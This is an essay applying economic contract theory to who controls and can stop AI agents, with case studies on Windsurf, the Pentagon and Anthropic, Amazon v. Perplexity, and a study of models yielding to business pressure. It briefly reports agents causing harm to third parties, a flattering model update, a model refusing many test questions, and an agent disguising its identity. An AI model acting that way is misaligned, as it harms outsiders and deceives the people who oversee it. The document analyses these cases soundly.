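The effect of giving the model's developer a veto over the agent depends on whether other models could do the job equally well. If they could, the veto lets the developer take a share of the gains, which discourages everyone else from investing, as when the skipper owns the yacht. If only one model will do, its developer can demand a share whatever the contract says about control, so removing the veto achieves nothing. A marketplace that can block the agent raises a similar problem, which economists have studied in a three-party model of delegation rights.

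Hart and Moore also find that assets that are useless apart should have the same owner. An agent's settings and log-ins are probably such assets. If one company holds the settings and another the log-ins, each can demand better terms by threatening to withhold its part.

They also show that no more than one party should have a veto over an asset. This is a problem for anyone who wants several people to be able to stop an AI agent, because a shutdown right is a veto over the agent's running, and in this model every holder can charge for not using it. The last row of the table shows that with two vetoes, neither company invests.

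But the result assumes that people invest in their own skills, which leave with them, and this may not suit agents. Hart and Moore note that if two people build a physical asset together, joint ownership may be better, because a sole owner would take all the proceeds and the other would have no reason to contribute. Much of what companies put into an agent, such as its instructions and stored records, stays with the agent, so it is more like a jointly built machine than a chef's training. The case against shared vetoes is therefore weaker for agents than it looks.

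### What happens to everyone else

In the rush for seals after the flood, the buying agent might keep buying long after the manufacturer has enough. Its contract doesn't forbid this. Whoever controls the agent can resell the extra seals and make 3, but waterworks that need those seals to repair their pumps can't get them and lose 5.

If the manufacturer has control, it lets the agent keep running, because it gains 3 by doing so and nothing by stopping it. The procurement company would do the same. Bargaining between them wouldn't stop the agent either, because together they gain 3 from letting it run and only need to agree on how to split it, and the waterworks aren't part of the negotiation.

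The waterworks lose 5 whichever company has control. With manufacturer control, the two companies now make 5 after costs, so the total is zero. With procurement-company control, they make 4 and the total is −1. Manufacturer control is still better by 1, entirely because it leads to better investment.

This follows because Grossman and Hart maximise the sum of the two managers' benefits, so by "optimal" ownership they mean optimal for those two. The manufacturer and the procurement company can therefore use the model to work out who should control the agent for the sake of investment, but the model cannot be used to work out who should control it for the sake of safety.

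In principle the waterworks could pay the controller to stop, since stopping is worth 5 to them and costs the controller only 3. Ronald Coase made this kind of bargain famous in 1960. But the waterworks would have to find each other and work out whose agent was buying the seals before the stock ran out. A liability rule that made the controller pay for the damage would turn its gain of 3 into a loss of 2, whoever the controller was.

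The choice of controller does matter for safety if one company is more exposed to the harm than the other. Suppose the waterworks are the manufacturer's customers, and it would lose 4 in future orders. With control, the manufacturer would stop the agent. Without control, it would have to pay the procurement company between 3 and 4 to stop it. In Grossman and Hart's main model, the two would make that deal at once, so the agent would stop in both cases. But Grossman and Hart accept that if something hinders renegotiation, control affects the total value as well as how the parties divide it. For example, an agent can place a hundred orders overnight, while everyone who could renegotiate is asleep. This is a reason to give the override right to whoever would lose most from the harm, even if another party has the most valuable investment.

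### Savings the contract doesn't forbid

The harm need not fall on strangers. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) used the same theory to ask when a government should run a service itself rather than hire a contractor. In their model, the person running the service can put effort into cutting costs, which also lowers quality, or into improving quality. The contract is too vague to rule out either.

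A contractor who controls the facility can cut costs without asking anyone. To be paid for better quality, though, it has to negotiate with the government and give up half the gain. A government employee needs permission for both. The employee also loses out if the government can take the idea and hire someone else to carry it out. If e is effort spent on cutting costs and i is effort spent on improving quality, the contractor chooses them to maximise

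c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

and the employee to maximise

½λ[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

where c is the money saved, b the quality lost through saving it, and β the value of the improvement. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the gains that the government cannot get without this particular employee. The quality loss b is missing from the contractor's formula, so the contractor cuts costs too much. The employee takes b into account but has weaker incentives for everything else.

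The procurement company could, for example, have its agent check fewer of the suppliers' certificates. Say this takes an effort of 1, saves 5, and makes the service worth 4.5 less to the manufacturer. The change isn't worth making overall, but the procurement company would gain 4. An in-house team would need management's agreement and would get at most half of the 0.5 left after subtracting the manufacturer's loss from the saving. That is less than the effort of 1, so the team wouldn't make the change.

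Now suppose that a better way of testing substitute rubbers takes an effort of 2 and is worth 5. The procurement company and an irreplaceable in-house team would each get 2.5 and pursue it. An in-house team with a λ of one half would get only 1.25 and would not. Across both ideas, the net gain is 2.5 with outsourcing, 3 with the irreplaceable team and zero with the more replaceable one.

In Hart and colleagues' model, private provision is always cheaper than public provision, but its quality can be higher or lower. They favour contractors for refuse collection, where a badly trained worker does little damage, and public provision where cost cuts hurt quality badly and there is little scope for improvement.

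They put maximum-security prisons in the second group. Private prisons in the United States were perhaps 10% cheaper than public ones, mostly because they paid lower wages. In a comparison by the state of Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff over fifteen months, against 21 and 51 at two public prisons. The state rated all three highly and played down the gap as a possible difference in reporting. At an immigration detention centre in New Jersey, the contract allowed the contractor, ESMOR, to hire guards who had previously guarded warehouse goods. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. ESMOR had also broken the contract by skimping on training, so gaps in the contract were not the only cause. Hart and colleagues call their findings "shreds of evidence", which seems fair.

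The parallel with AI agents is close in one respect, because a manufacturer can check that seals arrived on time and at the agreed price much more easily than it can check how carefully an outside agent looked at a certificate. But replaceability may work differently, because an in-house agent that records everything its operators teach it makes them easier to replace, which lowers λ and weakens their reason to improve the agent.

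Bringing the agent in-house also protects outsiders less than the prison example suggests. Hart and colleagues start with a government that cares about society as a whole, so it considers harm to prisoners when it negotiates with the warden, whereas a manufacturer negotiates only for itself. Hart and colleagues also assume that a cost cut never does more damage than it saves, though they acknowledge that real cost cuts might. The agent that makes 3 and costs the waterworks 5 violates that assumption.

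### Could a cleverer contract replace control?

The argument so far depends on contracts having gaps that only control can fill. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that the theory had not justified this. It assumes that managers cannot describe future events well enough to put them in a contract, but can work out what those events will be worth to them and use this to decide what to invest. Maskin and Tirole asked why the managers could not then write the contract in terms of what things are worth.

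The manufacturer and the procurement company can't list every possible flood and type of rubber in advance. But they may know that in some events one option will be worth 10 to the manufacturer and cost the procurement company 4. The contract can specify how much each company should end up with in such an event, and leave the physical details until later. When a flood comes, both companies can see what each rubber is worth, although a court can't. So the contract sets up a procedure in which they propose options and make claims about their value, with payments arranged so that each company does best by telling the truth. If this worked, both companies would invest and the total would be 3, no matter who controlled the agent.

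Grossman and Hart partly anticipated this. In a footnote to their 1986 paper, they explained that a manager might have a good idea of the typical value of a special service but be unable to afford a contract that described a different service for every possible event. Maskin and Tirole reply, in effect, that the contract needn't describe the services.

The debate then moved to renegotiation. The procedure may threaten both sides with a bad outcome to keep them honest, but they won't take the threat seriously if they know they would both rather renegotiate than accept that outcome. Hart and Moore (1999) responded to the critique in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* with a model where parties who can't commit not to renegotiate may do best with no contract at all. Maskin and Tirole find renegotiation hard to reconcile with the perfect rationality these models otherwise assume. They also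 show that, in the usual models, their result still holds with renegotiation if the parties are even slightly risk-averse.

Maskin and Tirole's logical case is strong but narrower than it may sound. They accept that transaction costs matter in reality. In *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (2002), Maskin called the literature's conceptual accomplishments "valuable and interesting" and objected only to its foundations. In practice, nobody seems to use their contracts, according to a textbook supplement from the Japanese publisher Yuhikaku. Scott, in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, adds that such schemes need perfect enforcement at no cost, whereas real courts are expensive and often can't tell what the parties did.

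Hart later looked for other reasons why contracts have gaps. Organizations and Markets' *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (2013) describes a working paper in which Hart and Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka argue that people leave gaps on purpose, because explicit clauses can make renegotiation harder. In related work with Moore, Hart suggested that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to, and that a seller who feels cheated may deliberately deliver worse quality. AI agents may not bear such grudges, though the people they act for might.

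AI agents could make Maskin and Tirole's contracts more practical. A procedure with dozens of reports and counter-reports would exhaust two purchasing managers, but software could handle it easily. However, both companies must also promise not to renegotiate, and to keep that promise they would have to give up the right to override their own agents once the procedure was running. This might improve investment, but the companies couldn't intervene if the agents did something neither of them wanted. The waterworks would be no better off, because this contract too only considers what things are worth to the two companies that sign it.

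### Promises nobody can enforce

Companies also rely on informal promises. The procurement company might promise, without putting it in the contract, to ask the manufacturer before its agent changes a material. It would keep the promise because it wants the manufacturer's business next year.

Grossman and Hart left this out of their model. In another footnote, they said it was unclear why reputation should affect who owns what, since it would help two separate firms as much as two parts of one firm. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy answered them in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002). They modelled informal agreements that hold only because both sides value the future relationship, and showed that ownership affects how tempting it is to break them. If the procurement company controls the agent, the company can break its word by buying whatever rubber suits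 it. Giving the manufacturer control removes that temptation, but lets the manufacturer take the benefit of the procurement company's work and refuse to pay a promised bonus. On this view, the best owner is the one whose ownership makes the most useful promises believable.

A company will keep a promise as long as the one-off gain from breaking it is no larger than the value of the future business it would lose. Suppose the relationship is worth 1 a year more to the procurement company than its next-best use of the agent. At an interest rate of 20%, receiving 1 a year forever is worth 5 today, so the procurement company keeps its promise if ignoring the manufacturer during the flood would earn it 3. If the relationship were worth only 0.4 a year more, its future value would be 2, and the company would break the promise. Emergencies tend to raise the gain from breaking a promise without making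 the relationship more valuable.

Easy switching has a drawback that the earlier example left out. A manufacturer that can change procurement companies in an afternoon is hard to hold up, but the procurement company then has little future business with it to protect, and so little reason to keep informal promises. A public record of broken promises might give the company a reason to keep them if other customers consulted it.

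A human buyer who ignored the head of purchasing might lose a job and a good reference. The agent has no career or future relationship to protect, and the procurement company can replace it with a newer model next month. Whatever ensures the promise is kept therefore has to come from the company that deploys the agent or from the way its developer built it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a similar point in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) with a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A person with the same instructions would walk around the vase, knowing that breaking it could mean having to pay for it, a bad reputation or at least some embarrassment. Many of today's agents would probably avoid it too, because their models have learned a lot about such situations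 from human writing, but an agent can know that breaking a promise is wrong and still have nothing to lose by breaking it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest borrowing the economists' remedy of "selling the firm to the agent". Designers could reward an agent for everything an owner would care about, instead of for one narrow task. For example, a system that labels photographs might also be rewarded for advertising revenue and penalized for bad publicity. This would probably make the buying agent more careful with the manufacturer's pumps. It would do less for the waterworks, because an agent rewarded for everything its owner cares about would keep buying seals for the same reason the owner would let it.

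## Who can stop an AI agent today?

On a Friday afternoon after the flood, the procurement company's buying agent finds 2,000 seals made of the untested rubber at a wholesaler on the parts marketplace. It adds them to a basket, pays by card, and agrees a price with the haulage broker's freight agent for a lorry on Saturday morning. This might take four minutes. At least eight parties could interrupt it, though most can stop only their own part of the transaction.

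| Party | What it can stop | How, and by what right | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (the user) | This order, if the agent has to ask first | An approval screen or a phone call, under its contract | The agent's work for other customers |
| Procurement company (the deployer) | Any one decision, or the whole agent | Changing instructions, cancelling log-ins or ending the program, because it runs the agent | Orders that sellers have accepted, and the lorry |
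| Model developer | Every agent the deployer runs on the hosted model | Refusing requests from the deployer's account, under its terms and usage policy | Payments already made, and agents on other models |
| Cloud host | Everything the deployer runs there | Suspending the account, under its terms | The freight agent, if it runs on another host |
| Marketplace | Trade on that marketplace | Blocking the account, under its rules of access | The same agent on other sites |
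| Payment provider | The payment | Declining the charge or cancelling the card, under the card agreement | The agent, and anything it buys on credit |
| Wholesaler | This sale | Refusing the order, which any seller may generally do before there is a contract | The search for seals elsewhere |
| The state | In principle, any of the above | An order to one of the companies, backed by penalties | Agents whose operators it can't find or reach |

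The procurement company has the most complete control, because it alone can both reverse a single decision and stop the agent. An agent of this kind is mostly a loop in which the company's software sends the model a description of the situation, the model returns a next step, and the software carries it out and reports the result. The company can stop the agent by ending this loop with one command.

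The developer can also break this loop by refusing to answer requests to its model. Depending on how the procurement company wrote its software, the agent may then halt with the seals paid for and no lorry booked, or it may switch to another developer's model and carry on.

A cloud host's power to stop an agent is blunter. In January 2021, Amazon's cloud business suspended the social network Parler over violent posts, and Parler was offline for about a month while it found another host. A similar suspension would shut down the procurement company's buying agent, along with its stock-record system and quite possibly its payroll. The marketplace's power is narrower but more contested, and Amazon went to court to enforce it against the AI company Perplexity.

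The state mostly works through the other seven parties. A court can order a bank to freeze an account, and the EU AI Act lets authorities order some AI systems off the market, but neither is likely to happen within four minutes.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day exercise with thirty experts in Valencia. It argues that whoever oversees an agent needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. Nobody in the table has all four. Only the manufacturer knows that nobody has tested the rubber with drinking water, and it has about the least power over the order. The developer could stop the agent in seconds but has no reason to think anything is wrong. The paper leaves open who should have the authority to suspend or revoke an agent's approval.

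### Log-ins, spending limits and mandates

An agent usually gets into a marketplace or payment system with an access token, a string of characters that the service issues and later recognises. A token can permit only certain actions, and it can expire. To withdraw permission, the procurement company cancels the token. Cancelling it ends access only at the service that issued it, so if the agent has accounts at ten suppliers, the company has to cancel ten tokens. Some services also keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires, because they check its signature instead of looking it up in a central list.

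A spending limit caps the damage, but a card company sees only the price and the payee, so it can't judge the quality of a seal. In the seal shortage, a limit would block the tested seal, which now costs three times the usual price, and let the untested one through.

Signed mandates are meant to be more precise. A mandate is a digital statement of what an agent may buy and how it may pay, signed so that any alteration can be detected. Google announced the best-known scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the agent as a potential attacker, so it requires ordinary code to do all the checking, without any language model.

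A buyer who is present approves the finished basket on a screen that no language model controls, which produces two signed mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. A buyer who will not be present instead signs "open" mandates, which can set conditions on the sellers, items, quantities, price range, total budget, purchase frequency and dates. The agent later fills a basket, signs "closed" mandates with its own key, and presents both sets. The seller checks the goods against the conditions, and the company that supplies the card details checks the payment. Each must refuse if a condition fails, and each can call the buyer back to approve in person.

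Suppose the manufacturer had signed an open mandate for 2,000 of the tested seals at no more than 4,000 in total. The wholesaler would have to refuse the untested seals because their item number isn't on the list, and the tested seals, at triple the price, would fail the payment check. The agent could buy neither, so somebody would have to decide what to do. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the mandate turns the choice of rubber into a specific right, and the residual right belongs to whoever can sign the next mandate.

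The manufacturer may not be the one who signs the mandate. AP2 lets sellers and card companies accept mandates signed by a trusted agent provider instead of the buyer. If the procurement company signs the mandate and lists both rubbers as acceptable, the order passes every check and the untested seals arrive.

AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample mandates in its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* last one hour. Routine purchasing needs longer mandates. Another example in the documentation allows one payment a month, up to twelve times, but a permission that lasts a year gives a faulty agent much more time to make mistakes. A budget condition works only if somebody keeps a running total of what the agent has spent.

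The larger gap concerns agents that hire other agents. The specification mentions that one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another, but does not cover this. The freight agent therefore works under whatever permission the haulage broker gave it, and the lorry stays booked after the buying agent's mandate expires.

These standards are still changing. Work on AP2 as a formal standard has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for log-in technology. EMVCo, the technical body for payment-card standards, has published a draft framework for comment. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), it would let merchants, card issuers and networks see what a customer authorised an agent to do, which they don't routinely share now. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard, carries AP2's two mandates. According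 to its documentation, one protects the business and the other protects funds, but neither protects a buyer whose agent orders the wrong rubber unless the buyer specified the right one.

### Whose agent is it?

Outsiders can stop an agent more easily if they know who runs it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses an analogy with road safety, in which training an agent to behave well is like giving driving lessons and building infrastructure around it is like installing traffic lights. The paper focuses on the infrastructure.

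One proposal is to tie an agent to a legal person or company. An intermediary could keep the name private and release it when something goes wrong, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Each running copy of an agent could also carry an ID, which would let a marketplace act against one misbehaving copy and trace any helpers it had created. Ordinary access tokens can't do this because each belongs to a single service.

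Chan and colleagues also suggest that online services give agents a separate entrance. During the rush for seals, the marketplace could close it and leave the remaining seals to human buyers. But agents can increasingly use websites built for people, so a separate entrance helps only if agents have a reason to use it.

Other proposals would let someone reverse an agent's actions, as banks already do with fraudulent payments. Merchants may resist, since it is hard to plan stock around orders that might be reversed. Easy reversals could also make deployers careless, because somebody else would pay to fix the damage.

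Another option is certification, where an issuer could revoke an agent's certificate if the agent changed or misbehaved. TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, is a discouraging precedent. It certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them, and one study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

A deployer can benefit immediately from installing its own approval screens and reversal tools, but agent IDs are useful only when many other companies recognise them. The deployer, which already has the most control over an agent, will therefore probably get better controls first.

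### What the developer can do

The developer of a hosted model has four main ways to affect an agent it doesn't run. It can forbid certain uses in its usage policy, change how the model behaves, retire the model, or suspend a customer's access.

Retiring a model is the most predictable way for its provider to stop an agent. In its developer documentation, Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Requests to the model fail once it is retired, so the procurement company would have those 60 days to test its purchasing instructions on a replacement. In November 2025 Anthropic also promised to keep the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists, but this doesn't oblige it to keep running them for customers.

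Developers can change a model's behaviour with less warning. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, found that it had become excessively flattering, and withdrew the update within days. Business customers can often avoid such changes by staying on a dated version of a model, but only until the developer retires it.

Suspension is the fastest of the four, and it has a safety advantage. If thousands of buying agents at different companies share a fault, the developer may be the only party that can stop them all at once. But suspension is a poor remedy for one bad order, because it also stops all the customer's other orders.

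### Windsurf

Windsurf makes a tool that lets AI agents write software, and in 2025 many of its customers used it with Anthropic's Claude models. In early June, its chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that Anthropic had cut nearly all the capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf for a group of Claude models, with less than five days' notice. Windsurf said it had wanted to pay for the full capacity. It bought what it could from other companies that host Claude, stopped offering the models to free users, and discounted a Google model.

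The press reported at the time that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told a TechCrunch conference that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting customers. OpenAI's purchase then fell through. In July Google hired Mohan and Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf. Claude was soon available in the product again.

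Windsurf was exposed in the way Hart and Moore's theory describes, because its product depended on models that another company controlled and its contract evidently didn't guarantee supply. The cut-off wasn't quite hold-up, though, since Anthropic made no public demand for better terms. Anthropic's position was commercially reasonable, since few companies would choose to give scarce capacity to a competitor. But the cut-off was not a safety measure, and nobody presented it as one. It depended on who was about to own Windsurf, so Windsurf could not have avoided it by running its agents more carefully.

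### The Pentagon

Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disputed what the department could do with Claude. The department used the model on classified networks, under contracts that had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 it insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two limits. He argued that current models were too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a picture of someone's life. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

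The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public stance. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined for now to suspend a separate designation under another law.

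It is debatable which side was holding up the other. The department had come to rely on Claude, and it feared that a supplier with its own views on war could withdraw the model when it was most needed. There is also a serious democratic argument that Congress and elected officials, not an unelected company like Anthropic, should decide what the armed forces may do. If a company can impose two limits now, it could impose more later.

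On the other hand, the limits were already in place when the department signed. The department demanded new terms after both sides had invested in the relationship, so the charge of hold-up fits the department better than Anthropic. The department could also threaten much more than an ordinary customer can, because it could damage Anthropic's business with other companies. Any supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it thinks dangerous, and Anthropic probably knew more than the department about how often its product fails.

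The refusal was a limited safety control. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within a day and said the agreement contained similar protections. A developer's usage limit binds a determined customer only if the other developers enforce the same limit.

In the court filings, the government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations. Anthropic replied that it had no access that would let it do either once the model was running on the government's systems. If so, its limits rested on the contract and the model's training, and it could not have enforced them by turning the model off.

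### Limits that come with the model

A developer can also restrict what its customers decide without cutting off their access. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) set out to measure this restriction. The term means the range of recommendations a customer can get from a model, given how the vendor trained it. Customers can change the prompt and the workflow, but not the training.

Suppose a model recommends the cautious one of two options with probability p when the prompt is neutral. To make it favour the other option, a customer has to push that probability below one half. The smallest shift that could do this, on a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, is

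½ ln [1 / (4p(1 − p))]

This comes to 0.51 when p is 0.9, 1.61 when p is 0.99, and 2.76 when p is 0.999. A model that nearly always gives the same answer is therefore much harder to move than one that usually does. Park assumes that the vendor's training sets a maximum shift for each situation. Outsiders can't observe that maximum, so the experiments test whether ordinary business pressure is enough to change the answer.

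Park wrote twenty business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a legal but more commercial one. In one, tests at a food plant show contamination below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing or halt and find the source. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times with a neutral prompt and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: duty to shareholders, looming bankruptcy, and competition. The figures for reversals cover only the dilemmas where a model started out on the cautious side.

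| Model | Dilemmas where it began cautious | Times pressure reversed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

Neither commercial model ever reversed on physical safety or honesty. They differed most on harm to third parties, where GPT reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. A company that switched from one vendor to the other would get different advice about third parties, probably without knowing it. Park had also planned to test Google's Gemini, but dropped it from the main analysis because it refused to answer many of the questions.

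In a second experiment, the two Llama versions ranked five groups with a stake in a decision. Before alignment training, the model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. After training, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42% of the time, and its rankings were about as lopsided as before.

The Llama comparison probably overstates the effect of alignment. The untrained version chose almost at random. Even in the ten dilemmas where it leaned towards caution, it chose the cautious option only 58% of the time on average, so a small change, or chance in a sample of 50, could count as a reversal. The training also taught the model to follow instructions, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The commercial models were small models from 2025, and Park deliberately kept the prompts simple. A customer who explained its situation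 at length might have more success.

Rigidity may also be useful. A purchasing director might be glad of an agent that won't approve untested rubber for drinking water, even under repeated pressure over the share price. Park accepts that safety and flexibility trade off against each other, but objects that the vendor sets the balance, tells nobody, and may change it with the next update. A manager who only wants advice can ignore the model. The limit matters more when an agent places the orders, because a manager who disagrees with it has to find a person or another model to do the job.

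### Keeping a copy

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without sending requests to the developer, so the developer can't suspend a user, retire the model or change its behaviour. It may be able to sue over a breach of the licence, but it has no technical means of stopping the model. A deployer can also retrain the model, which gives the deployer some control over the limits that Park measured in hosted models.

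A company that loses its closed model can fall back on an open one, but in 2023 the open one was noticeably worse. In a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Meta's open Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, on a scale where the best model of the period would score 100 if it led every test. The gap is much smaller now. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the leading open models on 3 December 2026 and checked when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a common index. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

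Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days of its lag have passed since then. The lag will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found a broadly consistent average lag of four months for the best open models since January 2026.

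With a 93-day gap, the procurement company's fallback is about as capable as the best model it could have rented at the start of September, which is probably good enough to buy seals. A defence contractor that couldn't use a Chinese model would have a fallback about as capable as the best model it could have rented in June.

A fallback changes the bargaining even if nobody uses it. Suppose a closed model is worth 100 a month to the procurement company and costs its developer nothing to supply. If the company has no alternative and the two split the gains equally, the developer can charge 50. If the company could instead use an open model worth 85 a month after running costs, an agreement adds only 15, and the developer can charge 7.5.

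The drawback of open models is the cost of running them. The largest need far more hardware than a pump manufacturer, or most procurement companies, would own, so many will rent. Through its developer Moonshot's own service, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But Moonshot can cut off customers of that service, just as the developer of a closed model can. A customer that rents from an independent host doesn't depend on a developer in this way. The host can still cut the customer off, but other hosts can run the same weights, so the host is replaceable, as the skipper was once the tycoon owned the yacht.

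Moving to a new model also takes work, because the procurement company would have to test its instructions and find out which ones produce different results. A company that has done this in advance can survive five days' notice, but having downloaded the weights may not be enough without that testing.

The same independence removes a safeguard for everyone else. Chan and colleagues note that no intermediary can monitor an agent run on someone's own machines, and they suggest relying on reports from those who deal with it. If such an agent started buying every seal in the region, its developer could not stop it. The waterworks would have to hope that the marketplace blocked the account, the card company declined the payments, or somebody found out who was running the agent and persuaded them to stop.

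## Can a platform shut out an agent that its user has authorised?

In the United States, a platform can still try to shut out an agent that its user has authorised, but an appeals court ruling in August 2026 made anti-hacking law a much weaker means of doing so. The case was between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user.

A user might ask the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon and buy it through their account. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. The user's computer then carries out the instructions. Amazon's servers therefore communicate with the user's computer and not directly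 with Perplexity's servers, and the appeal depended on this detail.

### How the dispute began

The companies first clashed in November 2024, when Amazon objected to "Buy with Pro", which let Perplexity's paying subscribers buy from Amazon through Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms, then broke that agreement in 2025 with Comet.

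In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, to identify its agents, and to respect Amazon's decisions about what agents could do in the store. Amazon can easily block an agent that identifies itself, so Perplexity had a reason to keep Comet inconspicuous even if it had nothing else to hide.

Perplexity replied that users' passwords stayed on their own devices and that Amazon mainly wanted to show people ads. Amazon disputed this and said it was worried about a worse shopping experience. Amazon also had its own shopping assistants. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) mentions Rufus, which recommends items and manages carts, and Buy For Me, which lets people buy from other brands inside Amazon's app.

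Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. For the federal claim, Amazon had to show that the company intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

### Whose access was it?

On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The court accepted that users had given the Assistant permission but held that Perplexity also needed Amazon's.

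This reasoning came from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the decision, a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their log-ins with that company. If the company continues after a cease-and-desist letter, its access is unauthorised. No court had applied this principle to an AI agent before.

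The injunction was due to take effect on 17 March, but the Ninth Circuit paused it during Perplexity's appeal and then threw it out on 4 August. The panel read "access" as entering a computer system, and noted that the statute applies to "whoever" does so, meaning a person or a company. It wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the user who entered Amazon's system, with the Assistant's help. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine.

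*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a second reason the panel gave. The CFAA is also a criminal law, and courts are supposed to resolve doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using agents.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the panel either. The panel thought the argument that the Assistant might miss the best price or product was weak and abstract, and it found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. The Californian claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

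### What Amazon can still do

The panel found only that Amazon will probably lose one kind of claim against one company, based on the evidence so far about how that company's product worked. The ruling does not give users a right to bring an agent into the store. The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It left open claims in contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs), and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

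Amazon can therefore change its terms, close accounts, or sue its customers, though few retailers would want to sue. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for those customers. If they are the ones who access Amazon, it might bring its anti-hacking claims against them instead. Goldman sees no easy answer, because website operators need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors but tend to claim more than they need.

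The ruling does not stop Amazon from blocking Comet by technical means, but this is hard in practice because the Assistant works through a browser on the customer's own computer. Amazon tried and failed to keep Comet out before it sued, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

Agents built differently are more exposed. Cooley notes that an AI company might count as accessing a website if it had more control over its agent, or if its servers communicated directly with the website's. If one of the pump manufacturer's staff used a browser assistant to order seals, the manufacturer would probably be the one accessing the parts marketplace. If the procurement company's buying agent logged in to the manufacturer's account from the procurement company's own servers, the case would look more like *Power Ventures*. The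 manufacturer has authorised the agent in both cases, and the order might be identical.

This is an odd basis for deciding who can stop an agent. It gives developers a legal reason to send traffic through their customers' computers, whether or not that improves safety. The judges were interpreting a hacking law from the 1980s, though, and they acknowledged that their task was limited to that.

### The dispute moves to contract

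Amazon asked for a larger panel of the court to review the ruling. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

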